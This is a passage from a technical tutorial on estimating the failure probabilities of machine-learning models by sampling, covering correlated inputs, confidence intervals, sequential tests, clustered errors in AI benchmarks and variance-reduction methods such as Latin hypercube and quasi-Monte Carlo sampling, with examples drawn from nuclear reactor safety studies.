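In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 between x₁ and x₂ leaves the distribution of each input unchanged but makes failure much more common. The sum x₁ + x₂ has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, so (x₁ + x₂)/√2 has variance 1.5 and standard deviation 1.22. The failure probability at t = 3 is 1 − Φ(3/1.22), or about 0.007, which is about five times the 0.00135 for independent inputs. At t = 4.5 it is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 35 times the value for independent inputs. A correlation of −0.5 would lower the failure probability at t = 3 to about 10⁻⁵.

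The effect can be far larger with more inputs. The earlier linear model had 784 features, a clean score of −10 and a weight vector with Euclidean norm 5. Independent noise with standard deviation 0.25 on each feature made it fail with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the features are pixels with equal weights, and a change in lighting shifts them all by the same random amount, again with standard deviation 0.25, the errors no longer cancel. The standard deviation of the score grows from 1.25 to 35, and the model fails with probability 0.39.

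For inputs that aren't normally distributed, a copula describes the dependence between inputs separately from the distribution of each one. With the most common kind, the Gaussian copula, the tester draws correlated standard normal values zᵢ, converts each to a uniform number uᵢ = Φ(zᵢ), and applies the inverse transform for input i. The tester can use this method to draw correlated values of rainfall, which is skewed, and humidity, which is bounded.

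### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 0.001. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 10⁻⁶. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, that cause occurs with probability 10⁻⁴. Adding the chance that both fail from separate causes, 0.0009², raises the total only to 1.008 × 10⁻⁴. Both safeguards are therefore about a hundred times more likely to fail than if they were independent, and eliminating all the separate causes would lower that probability by less than 1%.

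The US Atomic Energy Commission ran into this problem in 1965 while updating a study of reactor accidents. The consequences looked worse than in the original study, and the Commission hired a contractor, Research Planning Corporation, to show how improbable such accidents were. Bartel reports that the contractor put the probability of a catastrophic accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. The Commission recognised that the figures weren't credible, attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating common causes, and did not publish the update.

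Multiplying the failure probabilities of four safeguards that each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ gives 10⁻¹⁶, which is correct only if they fail independently. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause common to all four, the probability that all four fail is about 10⁻⁵. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that both fail because somebody maintained them incorrectly. Something similar happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, where the auxiliary pumps didn't work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Two neural networks that check each other's answers may likewise both fail in fog if both learned from photographs without it.

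A Gaussian copula can miss this kind of dependence. Suppose it gives two inputs a correlation of 0.5. When one input exceeds a level it passes once in 1,000 draws, the other exceeds its own once-in-1,000 level about 5% of the time. For once-in-a-million levels, this falls to about 0.5%. In the example of the two safeguards, the figure was 10%, and a shared cause behind a tenth of all failures would keep it at 10% or more however rare the failures became. For rare failures, it is safer to simulate the cause itself, for example by first drawing whether there is fog and then drawing both cameras' pictures accordingly.

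### When nobody knows the distribution

Trying several distributions can show whether the robustness estimate depends on the choice. Scher and Trügler compared independent noise with randomly correlated noise of the same total variance. The estimates changed noticeably for a classifier of iris flowers but hardly at all for a classifier of radar signals. Similar estimates are reassuring only if the distributions differ in ways that matter. Uniform and normal noise, for example, may give similar results because both perturb each pixel independently.

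A tester who can state limits on the distribution can bound the probability of failure instead. A probability box expresses these limits as two cumulative distribution curves, with the true curve somewhere between them. If an input has normal noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation between 0.8 and 1.2, the random number u = 0.99 produces an interval from 1.86 to 2.79 instead of a single value. The tester draws an interval for every input and checks the model on all combinations of values within these intervals. The draw counts towards the lower bound if the model fails on every combination, and towards the upper bound if it fails on at least one.

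For the running example at t = 3, with independent inputs, the bounds are about 0.00009 and 0.0062. They are easy to compute because raising either input always brings the model closer to failure, so only the ends of the intervals matter. For a deep network, deciding whether any combination of inputs in the box causes a failure is again the hard worst-case problem.

Sometimes a tester knows the distribution of each input but not how the inputs depend on each other. In the running example, the model fails at t = 3 only if x₁ + x₂ reaches 4.24, so at least one input must reach 2.12. A standard normal input does that with probability 0.017, so the failure probability can't exceed twice that, 0.034, whatever the dependence. This bound is 25 times the failure probability for independent inputs, and a sufficiently contrived dependence reaches it.

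*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* searches a permitted set of noise distributions for the one that gives a classifier the lowest probability of a correct answer, and uses that probability as its measure. The noise never exceeds a fixed limit per pixel, but the set needs further restrictions. If it included distributions that put all their probability on a single perturbation, the worst one would be an attack, and the measure would equal worst-case robustness.

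The paper's method restricts the search to mixtures of a few normal distributions. A small network sets the weight, mean and covariance of each component, and can base them on the image, its correct label, both or neither. The noise starts as a short list of numbers, which the program enlarges to the size of the image and squeezes to fit the limit. Gradient descent adjusts the small network to reduce the classifier's margin in favour of the right answer, while the classifier stays fixed. After training, the program draws noise from the learned distribution for new images and counts the classifier's right answers.

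With pixel shifts of up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, one network on CIFAR-10 stayed correct 97.2% of the time under uniform noise and 95.3% under normal noise. This fell to 76.3% under the learned noise, which depended on both image and label, and to zero under the strongest attack. In all 12 combinations of network and data set, the learned noise was more harmful than uniform or normal noise and less harmful than the attacks.

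The estimate, which the paper calls conservative, is conservative only in comparison with the ordinary kinds of noise. The search found a permitted distribution that causes failure about 24% of the time, but another may cause failure more often. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that restricting the search to mixtures makes the estimate less conservative than the true minimum.

The results also suggest that the search often fails to find the most harmful noise. Noise that doesn't depend on the image is a special case of noise that can, so the worst image-dependent noise must be at least as harmful. But the classifier was right 73.3% of the time under the image-independent noise that the search found, and 84.2% of the time under the image-dependent noise. The search for image-dependent noise evidently missed the worst case by about 11 percentage points. In a small side experiment with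 three components, the estimate fell from 39% after 100 rounds of training to 25% after 500, and the main results used only 50 rounds.

The method also assumes that the tester knows the noise limit and has access to the classifier's gradients. Letting the noise depend on the correct label is hard to justify for a sensor, which has no access to the label. The method works best as a stress test. A fall from 97% to 76% shows that the choice of noise matters a great deal for this network, which is a good reason to measure the real noise.

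### Sampling with many inputs

In *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, Scher and Trügler concede that their plain Monte Carlo sampling suits only low-dimensional inputs, because exploring the whole area around a data point would otherwise take an infeasible number of samples. This seems to contradict the rule that the standard error is √(V/N), since the dimension of the input doesn't appear in that formula.

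The two claims concern different tasks. Finding every small pocket of failures around an image requires samples almost everywhere, and the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Estimating the total probability of those pockets doesn't require such coverage, just as a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people can estimate a party's share of the vote without covering every street. Scher and Trügler define robustness as a probability under a stated distribution, so the rule applies to their method too, and they concede more than they need to.

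Experiments with large inputs support this. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* reports ten repetitions of its tests with uniform noise. For one network architecture, the results had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 numbers, and 0.025 on a data set whose images have 12,288. In *PRoA*, one network's inputs were images of about 150,000 numbers, and deciding whether an image passed took 5,000 to 10,000 runs on average, depending on the transformation.

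High dimension does cause two other difficulties. Failures may lie in so few directions that random noise rarely produces them, as with the earlier linear model. The distribution is also harder to specify, because the user has to measure or assume every entry of the covariance matrix. That matrix has 55 distinct entries for ten weather variables and 307,720 for 784 pixels. Scher and Trügler suggest modelling the noise only along the few directions in which the data vary most, but add that this would leave out white noise, which affects every pixel independently.

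## How many samples are needed and how sure the estimate is

Even with the right input distribution, a failure probability estimated from N independent runs has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/N). An error of 0.001 is small for a model that fails 20% of the time, but it is ten times the failure probability of a model that fails once in 10,000 runs. It therefore helps to divide the standard error by P:

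relative error = √((1 − P)/(NP)) ≈ 1/√(NP).

The approximation is good when P is small. NP is the expected number of failures, so the precision depends on how many failures the test finds. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%, and ten give about 32%.

Solving for N gives the number of runs needed for a relative error r:

N = (1 − P)/(Pr²).

In the running example, a relative error of 10% takes about 74,000 runs at t = 3 and about 29 million at t = 4.5. The formula requires P, which the tester is trying to find, but a small pilot test can supply a rough value. A tester checking whether P is below a limit can use the limit instead. For a limit of 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 100 million runs, which would take nearly 12 days at a hundredth of a second each, so testers often use methods that need fewer samples.

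### When the test finds few failures

The usual 95% confidence interval is P̂ ± 1.96 estimated standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. This approximation is poor when there are few failures. The standard error is also unreliable then, because the tester calculates it from P̂. A sample with unusually few failures produces an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

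For the running example, we can calculate how often this interval covers the true failure probability:

| Threshold and runs | Expected failures | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| t = 3, 10,000 runs | 13.5 | 95% |
| t = 3, 1,000 runs | 1.35 | 74% |
| t = 4.5, 10,000 runs | 0.034 | 3% |

Nearly all the misses in the last two rows come from samples with no failures. In these samples, the failure rate and its standard error are both estimated as zero, so the interval contains only zero.

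The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each possible number of failures instead of the normal approximation. If the test finds k failures, the lower limit is the value of P at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For ten failures in 10,000 runs, the exact interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018, while the normal interval runs from 0.00038 to 0.0016. The exact interval extends further above the estimate of 0.001 than below it. It misses the true P only when the number of failures is among the highest 2.5% or lowest 2.5% of outcomes, so it covers P at least 95% of the time, whatever P is.

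In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) consider the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error separately for each candidate value of P. For ten failures in 10,000 samples, the Wilson interval runs from 0.00054 to 0.0018, so the choice of interval makes little difference in this case.

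The choice of interval matters more when failures are very rare. At t = 4.5 with 50,000 runs, the Wilson interval covers the true value only 84% of the time, because a single failure pushes its lower limit above P. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval covers it 99% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues compare these intervals in a simulation that draws the model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, so failure rates of a few in a million almost never occur in it. For rare failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval is the better choice even though it is wider.

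### When the test finds no failures

If the failure probability is P, the probability of N runs without a failure is (1 − P)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of P at which this would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − P)ᴺ = 0.05, so P = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that P is at most 0.0003. (The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval has an upper limit of about 3.7/N, because it allows only 2.5% for error on that side.)

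A model that passes the test can still fail. A model with P = 0.0003 has a 5% chance of passing, and it would fail about 300 times a day in a system with a million uses a day. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from the input distribution, so it doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses.

To show that P is at most 10⁻⁶, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. To show that a model used a million times a day fails at most once a year on average, the tester needs about 1.1 billion.

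A model that meets the limit can easily fail a test that requires 3/limit runs without a failure. If its true failure probability is half the limit, it passes only 22% of the time, and at a tenth of the limit, it passes 74% of the time. A tester can allow for one failure by making the test longer, since the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 4.7/N after one failure in N runs and about 6.3/N after two.

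### The largest of 59 runs

Nuclear engineers use almost the same calculation to bound an output rather than a failure probability. *Efficient Monte Carlo methods for estimating failure probabilities* (Alban, Darji and colleagues, 2017) describes the rule US regulators apply to a simulated loss of coolant. The 95th percentile of the peak temperature of the cladding (the metal tubes around the fuel) must not exceed 2,200 °F. The operator may show this by running a computer model with random inputs and calculating a 95% upper confidence bound on that percentile.

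A rule that engineers credit to the statistician Samuel Wilks uses the largest output from 59 runs as an upper bound on the 95th percentile, with 95% confidence. The largest output is too low only if every run falls below the 95th percentile. Each run has a 95% chance of doing so, so the probability that all N do is 0.95ᴺ. This is 0.051 for 58 runs and 0.0485 for 59, so 59 is the smallest number of runs that brings it below 5%. The rule requires independent runs but makes no assumption about the shape of the output's distribution.

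With only 59 runs, the bound is often far too high. In the running example, the 95th percentile of (x₁ + x₂)/√2 is 1.64, but the largest of 59 values exceeds 2.27 half the time. Suppose the regulator's limit were 2. The model exceeds that only 2.3% of the time, well within the permitted 5%, but the largest of 59 runs would stay below 2 only about 26% of the time. With 93 runs the engineer can use the second-largest value as the bound, and with 1,000 runs the 39th-largest, which would almost always be below 2.

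Alban and colleagues note that the regulator also limits how much of the cladding may oxidise, both in the whole core and at the worst point. If 59 runs all stay within all three limits, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such accidents would too.

### Bounds that hold for any failure rate

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs without requiring a guess at P. For N independent results between 0 and 1,

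Pr( |P̂ − P| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the permitted chance of error, gives N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). Estimating P to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, whatever the model. If P is one half, the normal approximation needs about 9,600, so the guarantee roughly doubles the number of runs.

When failures are rare, Hoeffding's guarantee requires far more runs than the normal approximation. Estimating P to within 10% with 95% confidence at t = 3 takes about 284,000 runs by the normal approximation and about 101 million by Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality has to hold even for results with a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for values between 0 and 1, whereas the variance here is only 0.00135. Hoeffding's inequality is better suited to averages of scores spread between 0 and 1, such as the probability a classifier gives to the right answer.

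In this formula, the number of runs grows much more slowly with confidence than with precision. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% multiplies the number of runs by 2.7, while halving ε quadruples it.

### Checking the results before the test is finished

Testers often look at the results after each batch and stop when the interval supports the conclusion they want. This invalidates the methods described so far, which assume that the tester fixed N in advance.

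To show with 95% confidence that P is below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs with no failures, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. Each test is valid if she chooses it beforehand. But suppose she starts with 299 runs, extends to 473 if there are any failures, and extends to 628 if there are then more than one. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time should pass at most 5% of the time. Its probability of first passing is 5.0% after 299 runs, 2.6% after 473, and 1.8% after 628. The total is 9.3%, because each extension gives the model another chance to pass by luck. If she kept extending the test indefinitely, the ordinary upper bound would be certain to fall below the true P at some point.

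One fix is to decide on the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% chance of error equally among them. With three looks, each is allowed a 1.67% chance of error, and the test without failures needs 408 runs instead of 299.

A sequential test lets the tester look after every run. The classic example is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. To show that P is below 5%, the tester could start with the number L = 1, multiply it by 0.99/0.95 after every run without a failure, and multiply it by 0.01/0.05 after every failure. These factors compare how probable each result is if P is 1% and if P is 5%. When P is really 5%, the average factor is

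0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1.

The average of L therefore stays at 1, even if the tester stops as soon as L reaches 20. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a 1/20 chance of being 20 or more. So the tester can stop when L reaches 20 and conclude that P is below 5%, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. If P is above 5%, the average factor is less than 1 and a false conclusion is even less likely. The test takes 73 runs if there are no failures, compared with 59 for a test of fixed length, and each failure adds about 40 runs.

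Zhang and colleagues use a sequential version of Hoeffding's inequality in *PRoA*, their method for testing classifiers on rotated, blurred or recoloured images. After n runs on one image, the permitted error is

ε(n) = √( (0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n ).

The double-logarithm term widens the margin ε(n) to allow for unlimited checks of the estimate, and it grows extremely slowly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε(n) of the true value whenever the program stops. The program certifies the image once P̂ + ε(n) is at most the 5% tolerance, rejects it once P̂ − ε(n) is above the tolerance, and otherwise draws more samples.

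An easy decision therefore takes fewer runs. By this formula, at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, an image that fails half the time needs about 80 runs to be rejected, and one that never fails needs about 6,900 to be certified. Zhang and colleagues report average run counts for four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The lowest average, 2,420 runs, was for blur, where the network passed on only 17% of images. Images with a failure rate close to the tolerance take many more runs. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 14 reached the limit of 10,000 runs without a decision.

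The extreme confidence level is partly justified because, with 1,000 images and 95% confidence for each, up to 50 decisions could be wrong on average. But because PRoA uses Hoeffding's inequality, it needs about 3,800 runs to certify an image without failures at 99.99% confidence, while the ratio test above, stopping when L reaches 10,000, needs 224. However, the ratio test compares failure rates of 5% and 1%, so it would rarely certify an image with a failure rate of 3%, which PRoA could certify given enough runs.

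PRoA also defines failure strictly. It counts a run as a failure when the probability of any class changes by at least half the gap between the top two classes on the original image. Smaller changes can't alter the predicted class, so PRoA's certificates are valid. But larger changes often leave the predicted class the same, so some of the images PRoA rejects may meet the 5% tolerance.

### Many perturbations of a few images

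All these calculations assume independent runs. If a tester takes 100 images and perturbs each one 100 times, the 10,000 results are not independent, because some images are harder than others.

Let ρ be the correlation between two results from the same image, V the variance of one result, and m the number of perturbations per image. The sum of the m results has variance mV + m(m − 1)ρV. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the image's average, V(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. With n independently chosen images, the overall average is therefore as precise as one from

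nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. For 100 images, 100 perturbations and a correlation of 0.5, this effective sample size is 10,000/50.5, or about 198. Ten perturbations per image would already give 182, and no number of perturbations could give more than 200. Using 1,000 images with ten perturbations each would give about 1,800 for the same 10,000 runs.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for a model with a few weak spots. The earlier model that failed half the time on 1% of road signs, and never on the rest, has a ρ very close to 0.5, while the model that failed on every sign with probability 0.005 has a ρ of zero. If a tester of the first model draws 100 signs at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them is from the 1% that cause failures. All 10,000 runs then succeed, and the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 0.0003, although the true failure probability is 0.005. Counting signs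 instead of runs gives a valid bound of 3/100.

The same problem arises when language-model evaluations contain several versions of a question. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points over repeated draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as precise an estimate as 13 independent problems would. Coding tasks from the same software repository had a correlation of only about 0.04, so the tester has to measure ρ for each kind of test.

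Clustered standard errors correct for the dependence using the results themselves. To the ordinary squared standard error they add

(1/N²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where N is the total number of results, sᵢ is the result of run i (not the score function s(x)), s̄ is the average result, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different runs from the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reports that this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break European law, uses the same correction because its 600 requests are variations on 60 originals.

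The correction needs a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu used a related method, resampling whole templates, and with ten templates the intervals covered the true score 85% of the time. With coding tasks from a single repository, coverage was zero, because one repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval to match raised coverage to between 93% and 98% in these cases.

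### Error bars in AI evaluation

Many published evaluations of AI systems give no measure of uncertainty. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

Miller's paper is an attempt to change this. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and recommends reporting a standard error next to every score, clustered where questions are related. It also recommends calculating in advance how many questions a comparison needs. To detect a true difference Δ between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when they are equal, a test needs

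n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ω²/Δ²

questions, where ω² is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on the same question. With ω² = 1/9, Miller's example, a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. Small differences between rare failures are much more expensive. Telling a failure probability of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 separate runs of each model.

Bowyer and colleagues replied that many current benchmarks are too small for Miller's normal intervals. In simulations where the true value was known, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Clustered standard errors didn't solve the problem for small samples, and neither did the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to see how much the average varies. In their clustered simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters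 had the right coverage at every sample size, though the data came from the same model that the analysis assumed.

The two papers disagree less than this exchange suggests. Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But when failures are rare, even 10,000 runs can be too few for a normal interval, as the running example at t = 4.5 shows. A better check is to count both the failures and the successes, and use an exact interval if either count is small.

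Arawjo's simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items also led to a warning against bootstrap intervals. His software reports no statistics at all for fewer than 15 items. He prefers confidence intervals to Miller's standard errors because readers tend to assume that a standard error describes a normal distribution. For rare failures this is good advice. "0.001, standard error 0.0003" suggests a symmetrical range, which is misleading for ten failures in 10,000, and after a test without failures the standard error would be zero. (If another AI model grades the answers, its errors need a separate correction.)

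The right interval also depends on what the score is supposed to measure, according to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An estimate of accuracy on a fixed set of questions is uncertain only because the model may answer the same question differently each time, but an estimate of accuracy on all similar questions is also uncertain because the set contains only some of them. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, says that the ordinary standard error is valid for all similar questions but too large for the fixed set. It adds that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on all similar questions.

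The distinction also applies to perturbed images. If a factory's camera only ever photographs the same 100 parts, and the test includes all of them, the choice of images adds no uncertainty. More perturbations of each image then keep improving the estimate, without the ceiling of 200 effective runs.

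## Getting more precision from the same number of runs

A tester who can't do more runs can often still reduce the standard error by spreading the inputs more evenly or by using a faster model to correct the average. The gain in precision can be very large for the average of a smooth output, but it is usually much smaller for a failure probability, especially when failures are rare.

### Stratified sampling

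Stratified sampling divides the possible inputs into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number of samples from each. For example, the mean of u² is 1/3 when u is uniform on [0, 1]. The variance of u² is 1/5 − 1/9 = 0.0889, so the average of ten plain draws has a variance of 0.00889.

Stratified sampling instead cuts the interval into ten equal strata and draws one value from each. Between 0.9 and 1, u² ranges only from 0.81 to 1, and its variance is 0.0030. Between 0 and 0.1, its variance is 0.000009. The ten variances add up to 0.0111, and dividing by 10² gives a variance of 0.000111 for the average. This is one eightieth of the variance with ten plain draws, so plain sampling would need about 800 draws to match it.

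The variance of a plain draw is the sum of the average variance within the strata and the variance between the strata's means. If each stratum gets draws in proportion to its probability, stratification removes the second part, so it never increases the variance. It helps a lot when the means differ widely compared with the variation inside each stratum.

Failures rarely meet that condition. The pedestrian detector described earlier failed with probability 0.0001 in clear weather (90% of uses), 0.001 in rain (9%) and 0.05 in fog (1%). Drawing scenes in exactly these proportions lowers the variance of the estimated failure probability by less than 4%, because most of the variance comes from how many of the sampled foggy scenes cause a failure.

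A better allocation gives each stratum a number of runs proportional to πₖσₖ, where πₖ is the stratum's share of uses and σₖ is the standard deviation of one result in it. Out of 10,000 runs, this assigns about 6,420 to clear weather, 2,030 to rain and 1,550 to fog. The tester still weights each stratum's failure rate by πₖ, and the variance is 3.5 times lower than with plain sampling.

Allocating runs this way requires rough failure rates, which a pilot test can supply, and a bad guess can reduce precision. If the tester thought fog was harmless and gave it only ten runs, the variance would be about seven times higher than with plain sampling.

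### Latin hypercube sampling

With many inputs, stratifying all of them at once is as infeasible as testing a full grid. Latin hypercube sampling stratifies each input separately instead. For five points in the running example, the steps are:

1. For each input, divide the range from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals and draw one number in each.
2. Shuffle the second input's numbers and pair them with the first input's.
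3. Turn every number into a normal value with the inverse transform, x = Φ⁻¹(u).

| Point | u₁ | u₂ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.42 | −1.13 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.88 | −0.58 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −1.48 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 1.55 | −0.39 |

Each fifth of each input's distribution contains exactly one point. A third input would need another shuffled list but no more points.

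To see when this helps, write the output as

h(x₁, x₂) = μ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + r(x₁, x₂).

Here μ is the mean output, g₁(x₁) is the change in the average output when x₁ is held at a given value, and g₂(x₂) is the same for x₂. The remainder r is the interaction, the part that depends on the two inputs in combination.

If r is zero, the average over the five points is the same for all 120 possible pairings, and the only randomness left is where each value falls within its interval. For u₁ + u₂, this leaves 1/25 of the variance of five plain draws, or 1/N² with N points. The interaction depends on the random pairing, so its variance remains. The statistician Michael Stein proved the general result, which *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty* (Helton and Davis, 2002) sets out. For large N, the variance of the average is approximately the variance of r divided by N.

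In the running example, the score is a sum of the two inputs, so a Latin hypercube removes nearly all the variance from an estimate of its mean. An estimate of the failure probability benefits much less:

| Threshold t | Failure probability | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 12% |
| 4.5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4% |

A rare failure usually requires both inputs to be high together, and that is an interaction.

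The method came out of work on reactor safety. According to an account that Helton and Davis reproduce, Michael McKay told the statistician W. J. Conover in 1975 about a problem at Los Alamos. A computer model of a loss-of-coolant accident had 200 inputs and took eight and a half hours per run, so even 100 runs would have taken five weeks. Conover suggested the method that autumn.

*A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 2000), a reprint of the 1979 journal paper, tested Latin hypercube sampling on a model of the pressure in a water pipe after a rupture. The model had four uncertain inputs, and each estimate used 16 runs. Ordinary stratification split each input at its median, which gave 2⁴ = 16 strata, while the Latin hypercube divided each input into 16 intervals. Over 50 repetitions, the Latin hypercube estimate of mean pressure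 had about a quarter of the standard deviation of the plain sampling estimate. Plain sampling would need about 256 runs to match that precision. Ordinary stratification gave a smaller improvement.

McKay and colleagues also proved that a Latin hypercube does at least as well as plain sampling if raising any one input always moves the output in the same direction. Many neural networks don't meet this condition, but Stein's result holds without it.

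After the criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) funded the new method, Latin hypercube sampling. When the NRC reassessed the study in the 1980s, its analysts used the method for five plants. Bohn and colleagues recommended it for a sixth, LaSalle in Illinois. The NRC's software for such studies, *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE)*, offers both plain and Latin hypercube sampling.

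The points in a Latin hypercube are not independent, so the usual formula for the standard error doesn't apply and generally overstates the error. One can instead estimate the error by drawing several independent hypercubes and comparing their averages. Analysts studying a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico did this in 1996, with 57 uncertain inputs and three hypercubes of 100 points each.

### Quasi-Monte Carlo sequences

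A Latin hypercube spreads out each input's values, but the points can still cluster. One of the 120 pairings above puts all five points close to the diagonal. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods use points constructed to cover combinations of inputs evenly as well.

The best-known construction is the Sobol sequence, named after Ilya Sobol. (Sobol indices, used in sensitivity analysis, are a different thing.) One way to generate values for the first input is to write 0, 1, 2, 3 in binary and place the digits in reverse order after the binary point, which gives 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4. Each doubling of the number of points fills the gaps evenly. The other inputs use different rules for the digits, chosen so that the points fit together. In two dimensions, the first four points are (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4). Each quarter of the square contains one point, as does each of four equal columns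 and each of four equal rows.

For sufficiently smooth functions, the error falls almost as fast as 1/N, so halving it takes about twice as many runs instead of four times as many. Owen (2026) adds in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* that randomizing the points can improve the rate to almost N^(−3/2), so that halving the error takes only about 1.6 times as many runs.

The guaranteed rate for d inputs is (ln N)^(d−1)/N, which differs from 1/N by a factor that grows with the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, this expression keeps growing until N reaches about 10³⁴⁰. Owen points out that real errors are never as large as such bounds. In practice, the method works best when single inputs and interactions among a few of them cause most of the variation, but it is hard to know in advance whether this is true of a neural network.

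He tried the method on five engineering formulas with six to ten inputs, using 10,240 runs for each. Compared with plain sampling, it reduced the variance by a factor ranging from 3.4 for the position of a robot arm to two million for an electrical circuit. These formulas are simple and have smooth outputs, so the results give little evidence of how well the method would work on a large network.

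A sharp boundary between passing and failing causes more trouble. The standard error bound multiplies the unevenness of the points by a measure of how much the function varies, and for a pass/fail function with a slanted boundary that measure is infinite. He (2017), in *Quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous integrands with singularities along the boundary*, shows that randomized points still achieve an expected error of about

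N^(−1/2 − 1/(4d−2)).

With two inputs, halving the error takes 2.8 times as many runs. With ten inputs, it takes 3.7 times as many, close to the factor of four for plain sampling.

He also finds that the rate returns to nearly 1/N if the boundary is parallel to the axes. We can arrange this in the running example by sampling z = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 directly, since the model fails exactly when z is at least t. With 10,000 equal strata for z, at t = 3, only one stratum contains both failures and successes. The standard error falls from 0.00037 to 0.00005. At t = 4.5, however, all the failures lie within the top 3.4% of a single stratum, so 97% of tests would still find none, and the variance falls by only about 3%. Even perfectly even coverage can't help when the expected number of failures is far below one. (Importance sampling deals with this by drawing more inputs from the region where failures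 occur.)

Another option is to calculate the effect of one input exactly and sample only the rest. *On the error rate of conditional quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous functions* (2017) studies this approach, which can turn a sharp boundary into a smooth function. In the running example, the failure probability for a given x₁ is 1 − Φ(t√2 − x₁). Averaging this over random values of x₁ estimates the same overall probability with one-seventeenth of the variance at t = 3, even without a Sobol sequence. For a network, the tester would have to find where the score crosses zero along the chosen input, which takes extra runs for every sample.

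A fixed sequence gives the same answer every time, so there is no spread to estimate the error from. The theoretical bound doesn't help either, because it depends on a particular measure of how much the function varies. Owen (2025) explains in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* that this measure is far harder to calculate than the function's mean.

Randomized sequences solve this problem. Scrambling randomly changes the digits of the points so that each point is uniformly distributed but the set stays evenly spread. The tester repeats this, say ten times, and calculates the standard error from the ten averages. For a fixed total number of runs, more repetitions give a better estimate of the error but leave fewer points in each set, which makes the answer less accurate.

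Owen warns against treating the points like ordinary random numbers. The length of a Sobol sequence should be a power of two, and 1,000 points can be worse than 512. Dropping even the first point can slow the convergence. People are tempted to drop it because, without scrambling, it is all zeros, which the inverse transform turns into minus infinity for a normal input. Scrambling also removes that problem. Software may limit the number of inputs, too. In *Discrete Dynamic Event Tree Uncertainty Quantification*, Diaconeasa and Mosleh (2018) note such a limit for the sequences in their reactor program.

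### Control variates and cheap surrogate models

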